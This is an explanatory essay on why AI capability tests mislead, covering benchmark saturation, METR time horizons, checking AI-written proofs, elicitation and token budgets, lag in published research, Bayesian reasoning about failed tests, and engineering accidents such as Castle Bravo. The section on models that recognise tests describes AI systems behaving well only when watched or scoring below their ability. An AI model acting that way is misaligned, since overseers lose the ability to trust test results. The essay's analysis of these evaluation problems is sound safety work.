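Around New Year 2017, a newer version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. If those professionals are treated as one opponent, Master was at least 516 Elo points stronger. DeepMind rated it more than a thousand points above any human. Games against humans could not have revealed a gap that large, because a human 1,200 points weaker would win one game in a thousand. DeepMind got its figure by playing versions of the program against each other. AlphaGo Zero, for example, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Because Master won some games, the gap between them can be estimated, at about 360 points.

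Benchmarks reach the same ceiling when they saturate, which means the best systems score too high for the test to tell them apart. A system that fails on one problem in 200 would get a perfect score on a 100-problem benchmark 61% of the time, and one that fails on one in 2,000 would do so 95% of the time, so the two would often tie. Over a million tasks, though, the first would fail about 5,000 times and the second about 500. A longer benchmark could separate them only if its answer key was almost free of errors, because mistakes in even 1% of the answers would hide the difference.

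Britain's AISI ran into this ceiling within a year. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. That result implies a success rate of at least 78%, and AISI warned that its results showed only minimum capabilities. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded in every run it finished, so the success rate barely separates the two, though time and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 15 hours and $168 in a typical run, less than GPT-6 Astra on both counts.

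### What "at least 16 hours" means

METR's time horizons avoid saturation for longer than an ordinary benchmark score, because they use tasks of very different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled human, usually by paying professionals to do it. It then fits a curve to each AI system's results, roughly

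chance of success = σ(b(log h − log t)),

where σ is the S-shaped function from the standard model of ability, t is the human's time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

To estimate h, METR needs tasks that the system completes about half the time. It had few such tasks for Claude Mythos Preview. In May 2026 it gave an early version of the model an h of "at least 16 hours" and warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything longer. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. If a model solved three of five such tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. METR runs each task six times, but repeating tasks doesn't help much. On tasks that take people around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so more runs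 of those tasks would add little information.

In November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The longer scale is less exact because METR mostly estimated how long people would take instead of measuring it.

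Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect models' time horizons much more than the rate at which those horizons grow. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. ErnestScribbler found this pattern when reworking METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026). A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon would become 7 or 37 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could be further off if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

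A horizon can also make a system look more useful than it is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This puts the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work at a few hours at most, far short of a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. According to Faisal, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times as long. Hong (2026) tested six models on work from Epoch AI for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's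 index of AI capabilities.

Naam is right that a one-week horizon should not be read as a week of an employee's work. METR agrees, explaining that its tasks are self-contained and that its human times are those of a newcomer, who lacks an employee's knowledge of the project. His claim that the gap is growing is less secure. Between March and October, the agents' success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%. By October, they did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the tasks were comparable, the length that agents could manage at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

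### When checking is easier than producing

Each of these scores depends on a person or program to mark the answers. For some tasks, markers don't need to be able to do the task themselves. If they always did, no test could measure ability above that of the people who set it. Finding two prime numbers whose product is 1,022,117 takes a while with pen and paper, but anyone can check in a minute that 1,009 × 1,013 is right. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

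Mathematical proofs can also be easier to check than to produce, provided that they spell out every step. A computer can check each step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the company's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem took about 88 hours to produce and another 17 to formalise and verify, about a fifth as long.

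Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement matches the problem mathematicians meant. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers. A careless translation of a hard conjecture could therefore be true for a trivial reason. Reading a statement and its definitions is much less work than following a long proof, but it takes an expert.

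On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. An outside panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted said the batch contained solutions to hundreds of open questions, but the panel has not endorsed them. Some proofs have Lean versions, and OpenAI acknowledges that the others may contain errors.

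Errors appeared within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a mistaken sign had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, correcting proofs, statements and citations, which brings the total to 17 of 722, or 2.4%. This is a minimum, because mathematicians have not had time to read most of the papers. Independent experts had not confirmed the main claims when these reports appeared. The model may have done something extraordinary, but outsiders can't yet tell for most of the results that lack a Lean proof.

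Unclear writing makes the manuscripts harder to check. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays an article by Melissa Lee in *The Conversation*. A senior colleague of hers tried to read the paper on a problem he had long found interesting, and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it as a journal referee. Lee gave one of the prominent results to an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the output described it as a serious hallucination. That verdict may be correct, or the older model may have been too weak to follow a stronger system's work. Only a proof that someone can check step by step would settle the question.

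Much valuable work has no such check. For one of its new tasks, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and the staff found none of the designs useful. Faisal reports some progress, with METR rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" when every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. The designs probably received low marks because they were poor. But expert marking cannot distinguish a poor design from one whose merits the experts fail to see, and it would become less reliable as models approached the experts' own level. People in the 11th century could have settled their doubts about the air conditioner by switching it on. METR could likewise run a design it had rejected and see whether the results predicted how models later behaved, though that might take months and METR would have to choose which rejected designs to test.

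## Why does a failed test say so little about what a system cannot do?

A program that fails a test may be more capable than the result suggests, because the test itself may be flawed. In the Osprey example, testers who allowed the model one hour and no tools concluded that it could not reach the company's backups, but when given three days, it reached them in four out of ten runs.

A failed test shows only that a system failed with one combination of prompt, tools and budget. To show that the system lacks the capability, testers would have to establish that it fails with every sensible combination. One genuine success is enough to show that the system has the capability, because the capability only has to work under some realistic conditions.

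A success can also mislead, since a model may have seen the answers in training, guessed, or exploited a flaw in the scoring. Testers can look for these faults in the existing work, but after a failure they have to think of set-ups that nobody tried.

### Elephants and mirrors

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a subject does in a test, from competence, which is what it can do. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* credits Firestone with bringing the distinction to comparisons between people and AI, where differences in how researchers give a task can hide competence. It also cites Hu and Frank, who showed that a task's side demands, such as following an awkward format, can hide what a model can do.

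Animal researchers met this problem long ago. In the mirror test, they put a mark on an animal's head where it can see the mark only in a mirror. If the animal touches the mark, they conclude that it recognises itself. Elephants failed in earlier experiments, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *But do they all think they're fat?*, those experiments used small mirrors that the animals could not reach. *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant* (Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss, 2006) describes a test of three elephants with a large mirror. One of them, Happy, repeatedly touched a cross painted on her forehead. She ignored a cross in colourless paint, so she was probably not just reacting to the feel of paint on her skin.

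The other two elephants didn't touch their marks, though one of them, Maxine, used her trunk to pull her ear towards the mirror. In Live Science's *Elephant Self-Awareness Mirrors Humans*, Plotnik suggests that they may have seen the marks and not cared, since elephants love to cover themselves in mud. More than half of chimpanzees fail too, according to the same article. Earlier failures by elephants were therefore weak evidence, even apart from the mirrors. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* describes a study in which two elephants failed the test, although they could use a mirror to find food. If elephants passed as often as chimpanzees, both animals in a pair would fail more than a quarter of the time (0.5² = 0.25).

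The same review calls self-recognition in elephants very uncertain because the finding rests on one animal, Happy. That is a fair caution about how common the ability is, but her result is still good evidence that one elephant has it. In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) gave a series of mark tests, and one whale passed one of the initial ones. This result is less convincing because an animal that takes several tests has more chances to pass by accident.

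A larger mirror does not help every species. National Geographic's *Elephants recognise themselves in mirror* points out that gorillas may do badly because they treat direct facial contact as aggression, and that dogs rely on smell more than sight. Dale and Plotnik (2017), in *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, used no mirror. They asked each elephant to hand over a stick tied to the mat it was standing on, which it could do only after stepping off. The elephants stepped off more often than in control trials where they didn't need to. This test suits elephants better, but it measures whether an animal understands that its body is in the way, which may be easier than recognising a reflection. Researchers who keep changing a test until the subject passes can end up measuring something else.

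### "Let's think step by step"

An AI system can fail many problems that it would solve if prompted differently. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of an OpenAI model, already on the market, on arithmetic word problems. The model solved 17.7% of the problems in a set called MultiArith when asked for the answer directly, and 78.7% when the researchers began its answer with "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, a harder set, the same change raised its score from 10.4% to 40.7%. The researchers had not retrained the model. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, and writing out the steps lets it use the result of one step in the next.

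Even 78.7% was not the model's limit. With eight worked examples in the prompt, it solved 93% of MultiArith.

Part of the apparent weakness on other tests came from the scoring. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that test common sense, the model scored 12.7% with one wording of the final request and 54.3% with another. Guessing would give about 50%, so with the first wording, most answers were probably in a form that the scoring program did not accept. The sentence asking the model to think step by step had greatly improved its arithmetic, but it brought no real improvement over the better wording on StrategyQA and slightly lowered the score on another test of common sense.

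### Larger budgets, better tools and more training

Developers now train their models to reason step by step, so that sentence matters less. The elicitation gap now comes from other parts of the test, especially the computing budget. Every token costs money, so testers limit how many a model may use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how this limit affects results on the institute's hacking tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% time horizon of about two hours. With 50 million, it was about 14 hours. The second figure is uncertain because AISI's longest task in that set takes a person 12 hours, but the difference is still large. No model finished the 32-step network attack described earlier with fewer than 30 million tokens.

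A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. Newer models also gain more from a higher limit than older ones do, so a fixed limit can hide part of the progress between models. For models released over the past year, the time horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it with a limit of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. AISI's February estimate that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months came from tests with the lower limit.

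In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect outside hacking by giving six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than published tests usually allow.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
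| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench: jobs on a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: software repairs | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench: medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain was measured on only 12 problems, so 11.7 points means each model solved about one and a half more problems on average, and the gain varied widely between models. The two software benchmarks already allow large token budgets, which leaves less to gain from raising them. On HealthBench, the budget grew more than 600-fold and scores hardly moved, so a shortage of tokens probably wasn't limiting the models.

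Generous tests can overstate what a model would do in practice. In this study, a model could submit up to 999 answers to each problem, and any correct one counted. In half the runs, the model also learned after each attempt whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Whether the feedback is realistic depends on the task. A hacker finds out at once whether an exploit works, so a hacking test should provide it, but a patient who asks for medical advice cannot tell the model which answer was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer on HealthBench, scores fell, partly because models had replaced good answers with worse ones.

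Better tools don't always help either. Claude Code and Codex are programs that Anthropic and OpenAI built to let their models edit files and run commands. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared them with the general-purpose programs METR uses in its own tests, which it has not tuned for any one company's models. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat METR's program in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex won in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. So the elicitation gap can be small when testers already use a competent set-up, at least for those two models.

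METR also found failures caused entirely by the test. Its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. A researcher noticed this while reading the records of tasks on which the new programs had done surprisingly badly, and corrected the scores. Reading these records is much less work than building a new test, and a tester who skips it may report a scoring error as a missing capability.

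Further training can change a model more than tools or prompts can. In 2024 METR studied how much agents built on GPT-4 had improved since the model's first version. OpenAI's further training had raised the agents' success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's changes to prompts and tools raised it by less, and that gain could have been due to chance. This suggests that testers with modest resources may not be able to improve a model much if its developer has already trained it well. But the developer can keep training it, and so can anyone who steals it. METR (2024) therefore advises testers to leave a safety margin between what a model can do in a test and the level that would be dangerous.

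Estimates of the margin vary widely. According to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, a 2023 study by Davidson and others found that some improvements made after the main training helped as much as using 10 to 100 times more computing in that training would have. The programs around models have become much more complex since then.

A failed test is better evidence of a system's limits when the tester can show that a larger token budget would not have helped. AISI recommends plotting a model's score against its budget. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a minimum for what the model can do, but if it has levelled off, more tokens would probably not have changed the result. On the 32-step attack, the older model Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving within a budget of 100 million tokens, which McFadyen and colleagues attribute to the model's own limits. Better tools or more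 training might still have helped it.

Finding the point where a score levels off can take a large budget. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate on its hacking tasks. If each doubling adds three points, raising the score by 15 points takes five doublings, or 32 times the budget.

### How far behind is published research?

Most people hear about failed tests from articles reporting that AI cannot do something, and those tests are often of older models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how much older these models were. They found 112,303 candidate papers, published between January 2022 and April 2026, in a database of academic work. They kept the 18,574 that tested a named language model on an applied task in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. An AI model extracted the details from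 each title and abstract, and two people independently coded a sample to check the results.

Gringras and Salahshoor compared the most capable model tested in each paper with the best model available to the public at the time of the tests. In the median paper, that model was 10.45 points behind on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The best models gained about 12.5 points a year over most of this period, so the gap equals about ten months of progress. The gap widened by about four points a year.

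The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available reported this. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 when they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress. Those studies may have been done more carefully than most, but this is the only figure that doesn't depend on a guessed date. It suggests that much of the ten-month gap could come from publication delays.

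Many papers also do not report how they used the model. Of the full papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% mentioned whether it was on. An estimated 52.5% of all abstracts stated their conclusions about AI in general. A reader of such an abstract cannot tell whether the result came from a current model with time to reason or from an old one that had to answer at once.

Small shortfalls in a test can compound. If each of nine features of a test, such as the choice of model, its tools and its budget, brings out 95% of the performance it could, and the effects multiply, the test brings out about 63% (0.95⁹) of what it could. Gringras and Salahshoor also work through an example in which a score on software repairs falls from 80.8% to 9.9%. The example is only an illustration, because six of its nine steps are estimates and the other three switch to a weaker model as well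 as changing the test.

They did not repeat any paper's tests with a newer model, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change. One of their results counts against a simple version of the complaint. If old models were the main reason for negative findings, the papers with negative conclusions should have been further behind than the rest, but they were not (the estimated difference was −0.29 points, 95% confidence interval −0.79 to 0.20).

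The delay between testing a model and reading about the result makes a failure less informative about current models than a success. If a 2024 paper showed that a model could pass a medical exam, a reader in 2026 can be fairly sure that the best current models can pass it too. If the paper showed that the model failed, the reader learns little about whether current models would fail.

### Models that can recognise a test

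Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell that it is being tested. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported models that said during a test that they were probably being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Models do not always make this distinction correctly. METR noticed that GPT-5, running in Codex, sometimes ended a fully automated test by offering the user more help, although there was no user.

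Evaluation awareness matters most for tests of propensity. A driver who slows down for a speed camera shows that he can keep to the limit, but not that he does so on other roads. Similarly, a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently in real use. It could also score below its actual ability on a capability test.

A reassuring result can be much less reliable if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a test reveals a dangerous tendency 90% of the time when the model mistakes it for real use, but never when the model recognises it as a test. If the model recognises half of such tests, they will reveal the tendency only 45% of the time. Repeating the same test may not help, because a model that recognised it once will probably recognise it again.

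A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a worrying result less than a reassuring one. If a model does something harmful while it suspects that people are watching, there is good reason to worry about what it does unobserved. But a model that thinks a test is a game might do things it would not do to real people, so evaluation awareness can also cause false alarms. One remedy is to compare test results with records of the model's behaviour in real work, where there is no test to recognise. The proposals for evaluators inside AI companies would give outsiders access to such records, but only for models already in use.

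### How much should a failed test reassure anyone?

Suppose that experts think there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. It then fails a test. Let s be the probability that the test would have revealed the capability if the model had it, and assume for now that the test never finds a capability that is absent. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model has the capability after all is

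P = 0.3(1 − s) / (0.3(1 − s) + 0.7).

| Chance that the test would reveal the capability (s) | Probability that it is present after a failed test | Smallest loss that justifies safeguards, as a multiple of their cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 24 |
| 50% | 18% | 6 |
| 20% | 26% | 4 |

The middle row can be checked by counting. Of 1,000 such models, 300 have the capability, and the test reveals it in 150 of them. The other 850 models fail, 700 without the capability and 150 with it, so 18% of the models that fail have the capability. For a model that recognises half its tests, the figure is almost the same, at 19%.

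Passing the same test changes the estimate much more. Suppose 2% of the models without the capability also pass, perhaps because the answers leaked. There are then 150 true passes and 14 false ones. A pass therefore raises the estimated chance that a model has the capability from 30% to 91%, while a failure lowers it only to 18%.

Testers rarely state s, but they can sometimes estimate it by comparing a quick test with a better one. In the 2022 arithmetic results, the model solved 78.7% of the MultiArith problems when it worked step by step and 17.7% when it answered directly. Asking for direct answers therefore revealed at most about 22% of what it could do on those problems (17.7/78.7). A tester who relied on direct answers would not have known that their s was close to the value in the bottom row of the table.

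Repeating a test raises s only if each attempt has a chance to succeed. Osprey reaches the backups in about 40% of three-day runs. A model with that success rate would fail ten such runs in a row only 0.6% of the time (0.6^10), so ten failures would lower the estimated chance that a model has the capability from 30% to about 0.3%. But if Osprey can't reach the backups within an hour however often it tries, ten one-hour failures should leave the estimate at 30%.

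The last column of the table turns these probabilities into a decision. Let L be the loss if the model has the capability and nobody has taken precautions, and let C be the cost of safeguards that would prevent it. The safeguards are worth having if

P × L > C.

If there is an 18% chance that the danger is real, safeguards that would prevent the whole loss are worth their cost when the loss is at least about six times that cost. This applies the earlier rule for warnings to a safeguard that costs the same whether or not the danger is real. If the safeguards would prevent only half the loss, the loss has to be at least about eleven times their cost.

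The rule also gives a developer that finds safeguards burdensome a good reason to test more thoroughly. Suppose the loss would be ten times the cost of the safeguards. After a failed test with an s of 50%, the expected loss is 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 times that cost, so the developer should adopt the safeguards. After a failed test with an s of 90%, the expected loss is 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 times that cost, so it should not.

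### What developers do when they cannot rule out a danger

OpenAI and Anthropic take precautions before they have proof of a dangerous capability. OpenAI's safety framework has two levels for hacking. A model at the High level could remove the main obstacles to large-scale attacks, and one at the Critical level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused all internal work with the model except work that met stricter controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical and gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

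Anthropic was among the developers that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model would help novices make biological weapons. Its model was Claude Opus 4, released that May. But the company does not treat every danger it acknowledges as crossing a threshold. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

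Critics can object that this reasoning would justify any restriction. Nobody can rule out that a harmless-looking program has some dangerous use, so a regulator could block whatever it disliked. A company could use the same argument to keep researchers away from its models, or to push for rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

The objection is right about the bare phrase "cannot rule out", but it is weaker against the decision rule, which requires a probability. Suppose a model is nearly identical to one that the public has used for a year without trouble, and experts put the chance of a dangerous capability at 1%. After a failed test with an s of 50%, the chance falls to 0.5%, and the loss would have to be about 200 times the cost of the safeguards to justify them, compared with six times for the model that started at 30%. The same failed test can therefore support safeguards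 for one model and not for the other.

The rule is easier to abuse when the possible loss is enormous. Someone who claims that a model could do a million times more damage than the safeguards cost can justify them with a probability of one in a million. Part of the answer is to count the losses the safeguards could cause as well as their expense. Restricting a model's hacking skills also takes them away from most of the people who repair software, which could lead to a large loss if dangerous flaws go unfixed. It also helps to count only the harm that a particular safeguard would prevent. Limiting public access, for example, does not stop a model from causing damage inside the company. But nobody has reliable estimates of the probability or size of a catastrophe, and the rule does not provide them. People should expect to disagree, and they should at least show which numbers they are using.

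Anyone who imposes a restriction because tests cannot rule out a danger should state in advance which result would lift it. For Osprey, that could be ten failed runs of three days each, with good tools and a budget large enough for the score to level off. After those failures, the loss would have to be nearly 400 times the cost of the safeguards to justify keeping them. If no result would lift the restriction, it doesn't depend on the tests, and its supporters need to defend it on other grounds.

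## How can one reason about failures nobody has thought of?

Osprey's testers knew which capability they were looking for, so they could estimate the chance that their test had missed it. Nobody can make that estimate for a failure they haven't thought of.

Engineers search for failures with a method called failure mode and effects analysis, which grew out of American military engineering in the 1940s and 1950s. A team goes through a system part by part, listing how each part could fail (a relay can fail to open or fail to close, for example), why, and how the failure would affect the rest of the system. In a common version, the team also scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. A dead navigation light on an aircraft might get 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 and jammed landing gear 9 × 2 × 5 = 90, so the team would deal with the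 landing gear first.

The method makes people consider parts they might have skipped. But a failure that nobody on the team imagines never gets a score, however severe it would be. A long, careful worksheet can also make people less likely to suspect that anything is missing.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The planners expected a yield of 6 megatons (equal to 6 million tons of TNT) but got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

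A hydrogen bomb uses a smaller atomic bomb to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Bravo's fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron hits the form of lithium called lithium-6, the nucleus breaks up and releases tritium, a still heavier hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. But lithium-6 was scarce and made up only 37 to 40% of the lithium in the bomb. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to be essentially inert, according to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive. But the very fast neutrons from fusion broke up lithium-7 too, releasing more tritium. The bomb therefore made far more tritium than the designers had allowed for. The extra fusion produced extra neutrons, which split more of the uranium casing around the fuel, and that uranium supplied 10 of the 15 megatons.

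A failure analysis of the bomb could have included a row for lithium-7, but the designers thought it would do nothing, so they had no reason to list turning into fuel as a possible failure.

At least one person had allowed for a much larger explosion anyway. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), rejects the legend that the yield was a total surprise. The designers had calculated an upper limit for safety purposes at the request of the scientists running the test, who thought that 15 megatons was possible. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already set safe distances for aircraft using his own upper limit, which was higher still and which he could set without knowing anything about lithium-7. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives. (Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the designers' maximum as 8 megatons, which may be an earlier estimate.)

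Fallout from Bravo exposed about 665 islanders on inhabited atolls to excessive radiation. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom later died. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the expected yield, because a smaller bomb would also have produced an enormous cloud. The cloud from the 7-megaton Union test that April rose to 94,000 feet and was 45 miles across within ten minutes. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, but this argument is unfavourable to the planners. He and Ristvet also reject the popular story that an unexpected wind shift was to blame, because the winds at the important heights differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, which was within the normal error. If they are right, the false belief about lithium-7 explains the size of the explosion but not why fallout reached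 the islanders.

Bravo was the first of six tests in the Castle series. Nuclear Weapon Archive lists the forecast yield of each test in megatons, with the designers' range in brackets.

| Test | Original forecast | Forecast after Bravo | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 (4–8) | – | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 (1.5–7) | 8 (1.5–15) | 11 |
| Koon | 1 (0.33–2.5) | 1.5 (0.33–4) | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 (1–6) | 5–10 (1–18) | 6.9 |
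| Yankee | added later | 9.5 (7.5–15) | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1.8 (1–2.5) | 2–3 (1–5) | 1.69 |

Four of the five original ranges missed the result. After Bravo, the designers raised their forecasts and widened their ranges, and four of the five new ranges contained the result. The exception was Koon, a design from a rival laboratory that barely worked, reportedly because neutrons from its atomic bomb heated the fusion fuel too early. Learning about lithium-7 had not helped the forecasters foresee this, and raising the Koon forecast had made that forecast less accurate.

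### Epistemic accidents

Some accidents happen because a belief that people had good reason to hold turns out to be false. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) calls these epistemic accidents.

His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 flying between Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet lost an 18-foot section of its cabin roof. The rush of air carried a flight attendant out to her death, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into small panels edged with straps, so that a tear would open one panel and stop. Engineers also believed that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them in time. To check how the metal would age, Boeing had pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the aircraft's design life, without major cracks appearing.

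Boeing tested a new, properly glued fuselage in a dry laboratory. The Aloha plane was 19 years old and flew in warm, salty air, and faulty glueing had let salt water get between its metal sheets. Tiny cracks formed along a row of rivets and then suddenly joined into one that was too long for the straps to stop.

Downer thinks that nobody can prevent all such accidents, because engineers can't test an aircraft in every condition it will meet. They have to rely on their existing theories to choose which conditions matter. Boeing counted pressurisations because its engineers believed that these determined how the metal aged. The same belief led them to leave out salt and bad glue, so the test could not reveal that the belief was incomplete. A fully realistic test would have needed hundreds of aircraft and several decades. Until an accident happens, engineers can't tell that a well-supported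 belief is false.

Small doubts can also add up. If a design depends on 100 independent beliefs and each is 99.9% likely to be true, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is false (1 − 0.999^100), though a false belief need not cause an accident.

Downer compares epistemic accidents with what the sociologist Charles Perrow called normal accidents, in which several minor faults happen to combine. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a blocked filter, closed backup valves, a warning light hidden behind a tag and a stuck relief valve together led to a partial meltdown. Normal accidents are difficult to identify through failure analysis because faults can combine in so many ways. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The same combination is unlikely to occur twice, but an epistemic accident will probably happen again until someone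 finds the false belief, because other machines depend on the same belief. For example, two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months of each other in 1954, and investigators worked out why the first had broken up only after the second did.

The official investigators of the Aloha accident partly blamed the airline's maintenance, so not everyone will accept Downer's reading of it. He replies that his argument doesn't depend on the example. If some accidents come from false beliefs, and even the best evidence leaves some beliefs false, then epistemic accidents must exist. This argument is convincing, but it doesn't show how common such accidents are. Downer says that many accidents, perhaps most, could be avoided. He also admits that companies could use the idea to escape blame and that he has no simple rule for telling which accidents are epistemic.

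If such errors are unavoidable, why do airliners crash so rarely? Downer takes up this question in a later book, *Rational Accidents*. In the 2010 paper, he attributes the safety record to decades of lessons from crashes and the industry's reluctance to change designs. Aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with lighter composites because much of what they had learned about aluminium would no longer have applied. He expects epistemic accidents to be more frequent in highly innovative technology. This is a bad sign for AI, since companies now replace their leading models within months.

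### When the safety argument may be wrong

People can still estimate how much room to leave for failures that they can't name. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, begin with reports that put a very small probability on a disaster. Such a figure holds only if the report's own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

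P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, then the chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

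A 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong.

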